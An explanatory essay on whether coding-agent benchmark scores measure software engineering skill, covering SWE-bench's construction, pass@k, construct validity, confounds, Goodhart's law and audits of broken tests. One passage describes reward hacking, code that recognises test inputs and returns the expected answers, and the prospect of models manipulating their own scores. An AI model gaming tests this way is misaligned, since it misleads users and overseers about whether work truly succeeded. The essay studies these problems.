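# Do resolution rates and step counts measure what coding agents can do?

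## How coding agents are run and scored

A coding agent is a language model that works on a codebase through tools. A language model only produces text, so an agent also needs a scaffold, which is ordinary software that turns the model's text into commands, runs them, returns the output to the model and determines when to stop. Scaffolds vary widely in size. SWE-bench's website lists one, mini-SWE-agent, with 100 lines of Python, while others include their own file viewers, search commands and long instructions on how to proceed.

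People compare coding agents by giving them the same programming tasks and measuring the share each one completes, called the resolution rate. Researchers often also count the steps in a run, and some have treated that count as a sign of whether the run is going well. Both numbers depend on how the benchmark's designers build a task and how the scaffold conducts a run, which is easiest to see by following one task from start to finish.

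### From a bug report to a benchmark task

In October 2022, Zíma reported that a function in Django, a Python framework for building websites, lost digits when displaying numbers on a web page (*Filter floatformat drops precision in decimal numbers*, 2022). At 20 decimal places, 42.12345678901234567890 came out as 42.12345678901234400000. Zíma also found that this happened because the function converted exact decimal numbers into floating-point numbers, which hold only about 16 significant digits. The report came with a pull request, a proposed code change that a project's maintainers can review and merge. Django's maintainers merged it ten days later.

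SWE-bench, the benchmark from which many later ones derive, is built from reports and fixes like this one. To create it, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. They kept as candidates the 11,407 that maintainers had merged, that resolved a reported issue, and that changed the project's test files. Tests are small programs that call the code and check the result, and a contributor who fixes a bug will usually add one that would have caught it.

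Each candidate has four parts:

- the codebase as it stood just before the fix;
- the problem statement, which is the title and description of the issue;
- the test patch, meaning the pull request's changes to test files;
- the gold patch, meaning all its other changes, which serve as the reference solution.

A patch is a text file that lists which lines to add and which to remove. A script separates the test patch from the gold patch by searching the file paths for words such as "test".

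Jimenez and colleagues then ran each candidate's tests without the gold patch and again with it. A fail-to-pass test fails without the patch and passes with it, and it checks that the reported problem is gone. A pass-to-pass test passes both times, and it checks that a fix has not broken something else. The researchers removed candidates that would not install or had no fail-to-pass test, which left 2,294 tasks, 850 of them from Django. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, and its gold patch changes about 15 lines in a codebase of about 400,000. Zíma's bug became the task django-15863, named after its pull request number.

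A gold patch is the change that the maintainers accepted, and it can have faults. About four months after Django merged Zíma's fix, Issaris reported in *floatformat() crashes on "0.0000"* that the same function now crashed on zeros with trailing decimals, and traced the crash to that fix. The fix passes every test the benchmark requires for django-15863 because its behaviour defined the list of required tests.

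### One run, step by step

At the start of a run, the agent receives the problem statement and the codebase, but not the test patch or the gold patch. The rest of the run depends on the scaffold. In SWE-agent, which many studies use, the model writes a short "thought" and one command, and the scaffold runs the command and returns the output to the model (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, *SWE-agent*, 2024). Each such cycle is a step.

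The agent has commands to search for a file or a phrase, open a file in a window of up to 100 lines, and replace a range of lines with new text. If a search returns more than 50 matches, the scaffold withholds them and suggests a narrower search. A syntax checker runs on every edit, and the scaffold discards invalid edits and shows the model the error. To save space, the scaffold shortens all but the last five outputs to a single line each. The run normally ends when the agent submits its work as a patch. Yang and colleagues also set a budget of $4 per task, and if a run exceeded it, the scaffold submitted the edits made so far as the patch.

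The full record of a run, with every action and every response from the environment, is its trajectory. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, collected 9,374 trajectories from 19 agents on the same 500 tasks, and they use two runs on django-15863 as an illustration. Both agents used SWE-agent as their scaffold. One had Claude 4 Sonnet as its model and took 37 steps; the other had GPT-4 and took 36. (Neither model is current.)

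The two runs took almost the same number of steps but had little else in common. The agent with Claude 4 Sonnet browsed the codebase, reproduced the bug, made a single edit, checked the result several times and submitted a patch that passed. The agent with GPT-4 also found the right file, but it edited the code repeatedly, produced 28 syntax errors, never ran the project's own tests, and failed. Mehtiyev and Assunção describe the task's fix as one line long, and only three of the 19 agents failed the task. They chose the pair to make a point, so it doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show that an orderly, successful run can take nearly as many steps as a disorderly, failed one.

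The amount of work in a step also varies, so step counts from different scaffolds measure somewhat different things. SWE-agent's edit command replaces a block of lines and displays the new version in one step, while an agent with only a plain command line might need several. When the model's output is malformed, SWE-agent requests new attempts until it gets a valid command, and anyone counting steps has to decide whether to include the retries.

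### From a patch to a score

The test runner, a separate program from the scaffold, grades the agent's patch. For each task it resets the codebase to its state before the human fix, installs it, applies the test patch and then the agent's patch, and runs the tests. If the agent's patch does not apply cleanly, the original SWE-bench test runner tries to repair the patch's formatting and apply it again. If that also fails, the score is zero.

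The agent resolves the task only if every fail-to-pass test and every pass-to-pass test passes. A missing test result counts as a failure. There is no partial credit, so a patch that cures the bug and breaks one old test scores the same as an empty file. Write $r_i = 1$ if the agent resolves task $i$ and $r_i = 0$ if it does not. Over $N$ tasks,

$$\text{resolution rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i .$$

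In 2024, SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo resolved 286 of the 2,294 tasks in SWE-bench (12.47%). When two sources quote different figures for the same benchmark, they may have used different numbers of tasks. For example, Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports scores on 484 of the 500 tasks in the set, because Epoch AI could validate only those on its own machines.

Language models do not produce the same output every time, and an agent that fails a task once may succeed on the next try. Hence the distinction between pass@1, the probability that a single attempt passes, and pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts does. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the standard way to estimate it. Make $n$ attempts at a task, with $n \geq k$, and count the number $c$ that pass. Then

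$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

averaged over all tasks. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ attempts that contain no success, so subtracting it from 1 gives the share with at least one. For $k = 1$ the formula reduces to $c/n$, and with one attempt per task its average is exactly the resolution rate. Yang and colleagues accordingly use "% Resolved" and "pass@1" as two names for one metric.

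Chen and colleagues showed that estimating pass@k as $1 - (1 - \hat{p})^k$, where $\hat{p} = c/n$ is the observed success rate, gives answers that are too low on average. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) works through an example in which 50 of 200 attempts pass, so pass@1 is 0.25, and reports pass@10 as about 0.94. That value matches this estimate, while the formula above gives about 0.95. The error is small with 200 attempts but grows as $n$ shrinks.

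The gap between 0.25 and 0.95 matters much more, since both numbers describe the same system on the same task. Which one is relevant depends on how the correct patch is chosen. Pass@k relies on the benchmark's tests to identify it, but a developer with ten candidate patches and no such tests would have to find the good one some other way. Some systems try to do this themselves. According to SWE-bench's page on the Verified set, its leaderboard includes agents that run several attempts or add a review stage. Such an agent still submits one patch per task and reports a pass@1, even though it made more than one attempt.

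Coding agents usually get one attempt per task, largely because runs cost money. Mehtiyev and Assunção had one run for each agent and task, and they acknowledge that they therefore could not measure random variation. Yang and colleagues ran SWE-agent six times on a subset of 300 tasks. The average score changed little between runs, but which tasks the agent resolved changed considerably. A single success or failure on one task, like either run on django-15863, is therefore weaker evidence than the overall percentage of tasks resolved.

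### The line of benchmarks

When SWE-bench appeared in October 2023, the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of its tasks. A search program chose some files, and the model wrote a patch in a single response without running any code, so it was not an agent in the present sense. Agents such as SWE-agent raised the resolution rate within months.

SWE-bench Verified followed in August 2024. OpenAI had found that some of the original tasks were hard or impossible to solve for reasons unrelated to skill, such as a vague problem statement or a test that required an exact warning message not given in the issue. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 tasks, three to a task, and that a serious objection from any one of the three was enough to remove it. The final set has 500 tasks. GPT-4o resolved 33.2% of them with the best scaffold OpenAI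 tried, and the choice of scaffold can change a model's score a good deal. By February 2026 the best published score was 80.9%, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). In the same post, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

SWE-bench Pro uses the same two kinds of test but requires larger changes. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* reports that the average reference solution is 107 lines across four files, compared with 33 lines and fewer than two files in the original. Of its 1,865 tasks, drawn from 41 codebases, 731 are public and 276 come from the private code of start-ups. The best models at its launch, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, resolved about 23% of the public set. Those models are now more than a year old, so the figure is only of historical interest.

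By autumn 2026 the selection of benchmarks had changed again. Berndt, Ralph and colleagues found nine coding benchmarks in the reports that accompanied GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon (*Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools*, 2026). Only two, DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench, appear in all three reports. DeepSWE has 113 tasks in five programming languages, and people wrote both the tasks and the tests from scratch instead of taking them from past pull requests. Terminal-Bench has 66 tasks that an agent carries out at a command line, some of which go beyond software projects. SWE-bench Pro appears only in the Claude Opus 5.5 report, and SWE-bench Verified appears in none of them.

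Scoring has changed less than the tasks. Seven of the eight benchmarks that Berndt and colleagues could analyse in detail report the share of tasks passed, though two of these also use another model to grade the work against human-written criteria.

### Who relies on the scores

Developers consult these numbers when they choose a tool. Laboratories publish them with each new model to show that it improves on the last, and academic researchers use them to argue that one agent design beats another. The numbers have also played a part in safety policy. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which tracks dangerous capabilities in the company's models, used SWE-bench as one of several evaluations of whether a model could act autonomously. OpenAI built Verified because it worried that scores were too low and would hide a capability. Scores that are too high could also set off precautions for an ability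 the model does not have.

The benchmark records that a particular model, inside a particular scaffold, produced patches that passed particular tests in a certain number of steps. All of these readers want to know, more broadly, how good the agent is at software engineering, which also includes working out what a user needs, designing a system, reviewing other people's code and maintaining old code. The question is whether resolution rates and step counts measure that capability, and if they measure only part of it, which part and under what conditions.

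## Validity, confounding and Goodhart's law

A test runner can record whether a patch passes its tests, but nobody can observe software engineering capability directly. People have to infer it from scores, and the inference may be wrong. Psychologists had already faced this problem with tests of intelligence and anxiety, and they developed the theory of construct validity to explain when such an inference holds.

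### Construct validity

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as an attribute that people supposedly have and that shows in their test performance. In its example, a test's scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. If a psychologist only wants to predict sweating, that correlation is all she needs. If she concludes that the test measures proneness to anxiety, she also has to consider other explanations, such as that it measures academic ambition. She might then check whether the scores correlate with other signs of anxiety but not with career aims, as they should if she is right.

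Resolution rates have the same two uses. A score on SWE-bench Verified can be used to predict how often an agent will pass similar tests on similar Python bugs, which requires little theory. But many readers take the score as a sign of general engineering ability, and then they have to ask why some agents score higher than others. The reason could be engineering skill, a better scaffold, or familiarity with Django.

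Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) restates his 1989 definition of validity as a judgement about how well evidence and theory support "interpretations and actions on the basis of test scores". A benchmark's validity therefore depends on how its scores are interpreted and used. The same score could be good evidence for letting an agent fix small bugs but poor evidence for letting it design a payment system.

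Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, applied these ideas to computer systems that make decisions about people. They separate a construct from its operationalisation, which is the thing that someone actually measures in its place, and they list seven kinds of evidence that connect the two. For a resolution rate they would be roughly these:

- Face validity: the scores look plausible. A ranking with GPT-4 above all its successors would not.
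- Content validity: the tasks cover the whole construct and nothing else.
- Convergent validity: the scores agree with other measures of the same construct that researchers have already validated.
- Discriminant validity: the scores do not follow some other quality, such as how famous a project is, more closely than they should.
- Predictive validity: the scores predict related outcomes that did not go into them, such as whether maintainers accept the agent's patches.
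- Hypothesis validity: the scores support well-founded beliefs about the construct, for example that agents do worse on work that takes experts longer.
- Consequential validity: the effects of using the scores are acceptable.

On this account, validity is a matter of degree, and the evidence for it can mislead. Jacobs and Wallach discuss a score for the risk of reoffending that uses arrests as a stand-in for crimes. The score would probably agree with other scores based on arrests, but that agreement would hide the difference between being arrested and committing a crime. Coding benchmarks have a similar weakness because most of them use test suites to decide whether a patch is correct. High scores on several such benchmarks therefore do not independently confirm each other.

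### What a score can leave out or let in

Messick named two main threats to construct validity and thought every assessment has both. One is construct underrepresentation, in which the test omits part of the construct. The other is construct-irrelevant variance, in which scores differ for reasons outside the construct.

Irrelevant variance can raise or lower a score. Poor readers score too low on a test of subject knowledge if its wording is difficult, and someone who already knows the passage scores too high on a reading test. In coding benchmarks, a good engineer fails a test that requires an exact warning message the issue never gave, while a model that has seen the fix in its training data can pass without much engineering. Underrepresentation is easier to spot. For example, a benchmark made of bug reports has no tasks in which the agent reviews someone else's code or decides how to structure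 a new system.

People can disagree about what counts as irrelevant. In Messick's example, skill in explaining mathematical ideas is a distraction in a test of mathematical knowledge but part of the construct in a test of "mathematical power", a broader goal that American mathematics teachers had adopted. Vague problem statements raise the same difficulty for coding agents. OpenAI considered tasks with vague statements unfair and excluded them from SWE-bench Verified. But working out what a user needs is a large part of a software engineer's job, so under a broad definition of the construct, those tasks tested something relevant. They tested it badly, because the agent had no user to ask.

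It would help if benchmark designers specified the construct they meant to measure. *Measurement Without Validity* (Berndt et al., 2026) reports that construct validity has had limited attention in AI evaluation. Berndt and colleagues looked for it in the nine benchmarks they found in the latest model reports. One researcher, with some help from a language model, read the publications that introduced each benchmark and noted which construct the designers claimed to measure. The team excluded FrontierSWE because its blog post had too little information. Only two of the remaining eight benchmarks explicitly named a construct, so the team inferred one from the tasks for the other six.

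| Benchmark | Capability | Stated or inferred | Main scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | Software engineering | Stated | Pass rate |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Software engineering | Stated | Pass rate |
| SWE-Atlas | Software engineering | Inferred | Pass rate; pass rate on written criteria |
| SWE-bench Pro | Software development | Inferred | Pass rate |
| FrontierCode | Coding | Inferred | Pass rate; weighted score on written criteria |
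| SWE-bench Multimodal | Bug fixing | Inferred | Pass rate |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line use | Inferred | Pass rate |
| Vibe Code Bench | Web development | Inferred | Share of user workflows that succeed |

Vibe Code Bench is the only one of the eight without a pass rate. It tests each web application with an automated browser and counts a workflow as successful if at least 90% of its smaller steps work, so it still applies a pass mark, but to each workflow rather than to the whole application.

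The label "software engineering" covers three different sets of tasks. DeepSWE tasks require large changes from short descriptions. SWE-bench Multilingual tasks require fixes to reported issues in nine programming languages, and SWE-Atlas tasks require answering questions about a codebase, writing tests and reorganising existing code. An agent could be good at one set and mediocre at the others. Berndt and colleagues recommend studying the factor structure of the scores, meaning which scores rise and fall together across agents, to find out whether a single ability underlies them all. If scores on bug fixing and code review hardly correlated, one number for "software engineering capability" would average over two separate skills.

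Berndt and colleagues describe their findings as potential threats to validity and do not conclude that any benchmark is invalid. They also did not check systematically whether the designers had validated their benchmarks in other ways. One person's reading of eight publications can show that designers seldom define their construct, but not that the scores are wrong.

### Reliability without validity

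A measure is reliable if repeating it gives the same result. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025), a paper on language models as judges, attributes unreliability to random error and invalidity to systematic error. Repeating a measurement many times averages out random error but leaves systematic error unchanged.

*Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) gives a clear example with coding agents. Mehta tested four models on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, ten from each of five Python projects, with mini-SWE-agent as the scaffold. Each model attempted each task five times, for a total of 250 runs per model, with a limit of 250 steps per run. Mehta then compared the resolution rate with the submission rate, the share of runs in which the agent submits a non-empty patch.

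| Model | Submission rate | Resolution rate | Tasks with five submissions and no success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 |

Among the four models, all of which now have successors, GPT-5 ranks first on submissions and third on resolutions, while Gemini moves from last to second. Their order on resolution rate is uncertain because, with only 50 tasks, the 95% intervals overlap (36% to 52% for GPT-5 and 42% to 56% for Gemini). Still, GPT-5 had a 30-point lead in submissions but no visible lead in working patches.

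The last column counts tasks on which the agent submits a patch in all five runs and none passes. Mehta calls these silent semantic failures. They are silent because nothing crashes and every run looks finished, and semantic because the code is well formed but does the wrong thing. GPT-5 failed in 139 of its 250 runs, and 95 of those failures (about 68%) came from its 19 silent-failure tasks. The share was 80% for Llama 4, 40% for Claude and 16% for Gemini.

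One such task concerns Astropy, an astronomy library that converts a certain kind of array without warning when a user adds it to a table. The human fix removes the conversion. Claude treated the issue as a request to warn users and keep the old behaviour, and it spent 30 to 50 steps per run on the warning. GPT-5 made the same mistake in seven steps. Both models submitted a solution in every run, and none of the solutions passed.

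Mehta's explanation is that an agent misreads the issue in the same way in each run. Part of the evidence is that the failed patches resemble each other. GPT-5's have an average textual overlap of 0.27, compared with 0.01 for patches to unrelated tasks. That baseline is easy to exceed, because two patches for the same bug will usually edit the same file, whether or not they are right. Across all tasks, including the ones it resolved, GPT-5's patches to the same task have an average similarity of 0.29. If Mehta computed both figures in the same way, the failed patches are not unusually alike.

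The repetition itself is better established. On nearly every task, a model either succeeded in all five runs or failed in all five. An early SWE-agent study found much more variation in which tasks got resolved, but it used an older model. Misreading is only one possible cause of consistent failure, though. Eight of the 50 tasks went unresolved in every run of every model, and a test that requires something the issue doesn't mention would produce the same pattern.

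Mehta also tested whether agents notice that there is nothing to fix. For ten tasks, the gold patch was already in the codebase when the agent started, but the agent still received the original bug report. The right response was to try to reproduce the bug, find it gone and submit an empty patch. Each model had 50 runs and submitted changes in 60% to 90% of them. GPT-5 did best, submitting an empty patch in 40% of its runs. The count may overstate the harm, because any non-empty patch counts as a mistake, even one that only adds a test. But resolution rates on SWE-bench miss this problem entirely, because every task has a bug in it and the benchmark therefore never penalizes an agent for always changing something.

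An obvious objection is that criticizing submission rate attacks a straw man, since no serious leaderboard ranks agents by it. Mehta agrees about leaderboards but replies that companies using agents day to day rarely have a trustworthy test for each fix, so they watch whether runs finish, which is close to watching the submission rate. Mehta adds that leaderboards usually report a single attempt per task, which is a noisy estimate. The first reply is convincing, but the second concerns reliability and does not answer the objection.

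The study holds up as a warning about monitoring. Its use for leaderboards is limited because Mehta judges submission rates against resolution rates, which makes passing the tests the standard, and Mehta concedes that the test suites can be incomplete. Cronbach and Meehl noted that checking each standard against a more fundamental one could go on forever, and that researchers need construct validation when no available standard is fully adequate. Mehta also wrongly treats Gemini's low submission rate as modesty in calling its failures honest. In all five runs of one plotting-library task, Gemini repeated the same search commands until it reached the 250-step limit, so it was stuck in a loop rather than choosing to abstain.

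### Confounding

A comparison of accurate scores can still mislead if there is a confound, meaning a factor that varies along with the one a researcher is studying and could explain the difference. Jacobs and Wallach describe American health-care software that selected patients for extra support by predicting their future costs, on the assumption that the sickest patients cost the most. But costs also depend on access to care, so they can misrepresent need even if nobody manipulates them. Black patients had much lower past costs than white patients with comparable needs, and in one system they made up only 18% of the patients selected.

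Task difficulty can do the same to coding agents. Suppose two agents are equally good, and each resolves 80% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones. One takes a benchmark in which 80% of the tasks are easy, and the other takes one in which 40% are easy. Their scores are

$$0.8 \times 80 + 0.2 \times 30 = 70\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.4 \times 80 + 0.6 \times 30 = 50\%.$$

The whole 20-point gap comes from the choice of tasks. A researcher who knew which tasks were easy could compare the agents on easy and hard tasks separately, and the gap would vanish.

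That requires a record of each task's difficulty. Berndt and colleagues checked seven benchmarks, excluding FrontierCode because its tasks are not public, and found information about difficulty in two. Terminal-Bench estimates how long each task would take an expert, and SWE-bench Pro marks some tasks as hard. Four of the seven list each task's programming language. Earlier studies cited by Berndt and colleagues found lower success with more complex fixes and larger codebases. Both are therefore plausible confounds, although a correlation with success does not prove that either causes the difference.

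### Goodhart's law

Scores can also go wrong because people try to raise them. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about British monetary policy, that a statistical pattern is likely to break down once someone tries to use it for control. According to FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, the best-known wording is Strathern's, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Her paper, *'Improving ratings'* (1997), was about the auditing of British universities. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) credits the social scientist Donald Campbell with noticing the problem first. Campbell also argued that the more weight an indicator has in decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it was supposed to monitor.

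In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define a Goodhart effect as one in which optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and the measure used as its proxy to collapse. They distinguish four variants, which often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart needs nothing more than an imperfect measure and someone who picks the highest score. Let $G$ be a model's true advantage over the average model, in percentage points, and let $M$ be its measured advantage, so that $M = G + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is noise. If $G$ and $\varepsilon$ are independent and normally distributed around zero, with standard deviations $\sigma_G$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon$, then

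$$E[G \mid M = m] = \frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}\, m .$$

If true differences between models have a standard deviation of 3 points and noise has a standard deviation of 2, the expected true advantage is 9/13 of the observed one. A model that scores 6 points above average therefore has an expected true advantage of about 4.2 points, because models with a true advantage of 4 points and 2 points of good luck are far more common than models with a true advantage of 8 points and 2 points of bad luck.

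Noise of 2 points is realistic. For an agent that resolves 80% of 500 tasks, the chance involved in which tasks the benchmark happens to contain gives a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. With 113 tasks, the size of DeepSWE, it is about 3.8, and the expected advantage falls from 4.2 points to 2.3. (Agents that attempt the same tasks share some of this luck, so comparisons between them are somewhat better than that.)

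Manheim and Garrabrant call this variant unavoidable, whereas *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, describes it as probably the easiest to beat, using Bayesian statistics. The formula above is that Bayesian correction. It gives a better estimate of each model's advantage but multiplies every score by the same fraction, so the ranking doesn't change and is still affected by luck.

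The calculation also assumes that very large errors are rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the harm from optimizing a measure depends on how common such errors are. When they are common enough, pushing the measure higher can worsen results on the true goal, which they call the strong form of the law. In the weak form, pushing it higher just stops helping. Suppose we change the example so that one model in 20 has seen many of the solutions and gains 15 points as a result. A model that scores 6 points above the average for the other models still has an expected true advantage of about 4 points. But a model that scores 15 points above that average has almost certainly seen the solutions, and its expected true advantage is close to zero.

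Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation moves a measure into a range where its earlier relationship with the goal no longer holds. For example, a benchmark might have 90% sound tasks and 10% whose tests require a detail missing from the problem statement. While scores are low, better agents resolve more of the sound tasks, so the score tracks skill. An agent that already resolves every sound task can improve its score only by guessing or remembering the missing details. A rise from 90% to 95% would then reflect guessing or memory rather than the skill behind a rise from 60% to 65%, and this change could not be predicted from weaker agents' scores.

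In causal Goodhart, someone changes a measure, or one of its causes, in a way that does not advance the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of models that score other models' answers, gives an example. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so length correlates with quality, but selecting for length alone gives longer answers that are no better. Step counts could mislead a developer in the same way. If easy tasks lead to runs that are both shorter and more successful, short runs will succeed more often, but forcing the agent to stop early won't make a hard task easier. A developer can also raise the resolution rate by writing the test commands for Django and the other benchmark projects into the scaffold's instructions, which saves the agent work on those projects but doesn't help it with a customer's code.

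Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with different aims. The seller of a model wants a high score and the buyer wants an accurate one, so a seller might try 30 combinations of prompts and settings and publish the best result. Incentives can also create the conflict. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, possibly a legend, that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect the money. Training that rewards a model for passing tests can create a similar problem, because code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers earns the same reward as a real fix. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left this variant out of its results because the models of 2022 were not capable enough to manipulate their own scores, but warned that later models might be.

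### Why the remedies differ

Confounding and Goodhart effects can look alike on a leaderboard, and one can turn into the other. For example, the correlation between short runs and success is an ordinary confound while people only observe it, but it becomes a Goodhart effect when a developer shortens runs to get more successes.

A researcher can deal with a confound by holding the other factor constant, assigning it at random, or comparing results within each level of it. Keeping tasks secret does not help with this. If one model runs in a better scaffold than the other, the comparison is as misleading on new tasks as on old ones. Goodhart effects call for measures that follow the goal more closely and are harder to corrupt, the two problems that Manheim sets for metric designers. For coding agents, that could mean replacing tasks regularly, keeping some of them private, or checking patches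 by means other than the tests that developers optimise for. Careful experimental control is not enough, because even when two models face the same tasks with the same scaffold and budget, the one with the higher score may be worse at software engineering if its developer trained it to do well on those tasks and the other model's developer did not.

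## What passing the tests establishes

A score can mislead even when nobody has tried to raise it, because tests give the wrong result for some patches. Most benchmark tests began as a maintainer's check on one particular fix. SWE-bench and its successors use them for the harder job of telling good fixes from bad ones among patches the maintainer never saw. The tests sometimes fail a correct patch and sometimes pass a wrong one, and how much a pass establishes depends on how often each happens.

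### Two kinds of mistake

Call a patch correct if it does what the problem statement asks and breaks nothing else. Let $a$ be the chance that a correct patch passes the tests, $b$ the chance that an incorrect patch passes, and $c$ the share of tasks for which the agent really writes a correct patch. The expected resolution rate $p$ is then

$$p = ac + b(1-c).$$

With perfect tests, $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, so the resolution rate equals $c$. With imperfect tests, the worse agent can come out ahead:

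| Agent | $c$ | $a$ | $b$ | Resolution rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.85 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 61% |
| B | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.15 × 0.40 = 63% |

Agent A solves ten more tasks in every hundred and still loses by two points.

Agents that face the same tests can have different values of $a$ and $b$ because both values are averages over the patches each agent writes. Suppose the tests call a function by a name that the problem statement doesn't give. An agent that tends to choose the same names as the project's maintainers will pass more often than an equally good agent that chooses others. Agents can also differ in the kinds of wrong patches they write. A patch that crashes at once fails almost any test, but one that handles only the example in the bug report often passes.

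The true share is $c = (p - b)/(a - b)$, but nobody knows $a$ and $b$ exactly, because measuring them requires another reliable way to tell correct patches from incorrect ones. Researchers have instead looked for one kind of mistake at a time.

### Correct patches that fail

In the February 2026 audit that led it to drop SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI looked mainly for tests that reject correct solutions. The auditors took the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 independent runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The audit found serious faults in the tests or problem statements of 82 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of them, the tests require a particular implementation (OpenAI calls these narrow tests). In 26, the tests check for behaviour that the problem statement never mentions (wide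 tests). The other seven have assorted faults.

The task pylint-4551 has narrow tests. The task is to fix pyreverse, a tool that comes with the Python code checker Pylint and draws diagrams of a program's classes. Pyreverse ignored type hints, which are notes in the code that specify, for example, that a variable holds text. The human fix added a function named `get_annotation`, and the test file starts by importing it. The name isn't in the problem statement. If an agent's patch reads type hints correctly but calls its function something else, the import fails and none of the tests in the file run.

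The task sympy-18199 has wide tests. SymPy is a library for symbolic mathematics, and one of its functions finds the numbers $x$ for which $x^n$ and a given number $k$ leave the same remainder on division by $m$. According to the issue, the function misses the solution $x = 0$ when $k$ is a multiple of $m$. The pull request that fixed this also fixed two other reported issues, and its tests cover all three, but the problem statement describes only this one. In OpenAI's runs, models often made the requested fix correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

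Both tasks had passed the 2024 review that created SWE-bench Verified. This kind of mismatch is hard to see without comparing the tests, the issue and the original pull request.

The 59.4% refers to 82 of the 138 tasks that OpenAI picked because its model had trouble with them. Those 82 are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Faulty tests are likely to be concentrated among the tasks OpenAI picked, so the rate doesn't show how common they are in the other 362. Some press coverage applied the rate to the whole benchmark, including The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark*, which applies it to "the benchmark's tasks".

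That doesn't mean the other 362 are sound. Since o3 solved them consistently, their tests must accept some patches, but some of those may be wrong. An audit that starts from failures will mostly miss tests that are too easy to pass.

An agent that passed every task except the 82 would score 83.6%. *Before You Score the Model, Score the Benchmark* (Centre for Software Excellence, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 had scored 87.6% by May 2026, so it must have passed at least about 20 of the 82. OpenAI called the flawed tasks extremely difficult or impossible, but evidently many are not impossible. An agent can guess an unstated function name or remember it from its training data, and OpenAI's own probes suggest that the latter has happened.

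### What a high score on SWE-bench Pro means

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, and Pro's designers had tried to prevent these faults. According to Scale Labs, experts wrote a list of requirements for each task and, for some tasks, described the interface (the names and inputs that other code relies on). People also checked that the tests were relevant and gave stable results.

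Five months later OpenAI audited Pro's 731 public tasks and withdrew its recommendation. An automated filter checked the problem statements, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes two reviews of those 286. In one, agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, explored each codebase, ran tests and studied failed attempts, and then a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks. In the other, five engineers examined each task and formed a view before they saw the filter's analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

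The faults are mostly of four kinds:

- Overly strict tests enforce implementation details that the problem statement doesn't give.
- Underspecified problem statements leave out requirements that the tests enforce and that an agent could not reasonably infer.
- Misleading problem statements point towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.
- Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested change, so an incomplete patch can pass.

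Low-coverage tests raise $b$, and the other faults lower $a$. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, low coverage was the engineers' most common label, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had let through, so both counts leave out any low-coverage tests the filter missed.

Between the first published scores and the audit, the best score on Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks were impossible, no agent could score above 70%. A score of 80.3% means 587 tasks passed, and even an agent that passed every sound task must have passed many broken ones as well:

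| | Agent-assisted review | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Sound tasks | 531 | 482 |
| Fewest broken tasks among the 587 passed | 56 | 105 |
| Tasks with low-coverage tests as the main fault | about 30 | about 69 |
| Fewest passes on tasks with other faults | about 26 | about 36 |

Weak tests explain part of the excess, since they make a task easier to pass. They can't explain all of it on either count, because at least a few dozen passes came on tasks whose tests or problem statements should have made passing harder. In those cases the agent may have guessed well, known the project's conventions or seen leaked answers.

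The true performance on sound tasks could lie anywhere in a wide range. Let $s$ be the share of sound tasks that the agent passes and $q$ the share of broken ones. Taking OpenAI's round estimate,

$$0.7s + 0.3q = 0.803.$$

If the agent passed every broken task, $s$ would be 72%, and if it passed every sound task, $q$ would be 34%. So $s$ is between 72% and 100%, and two agents with the same headline score could be 28 percentage points apart on the sound tasks.

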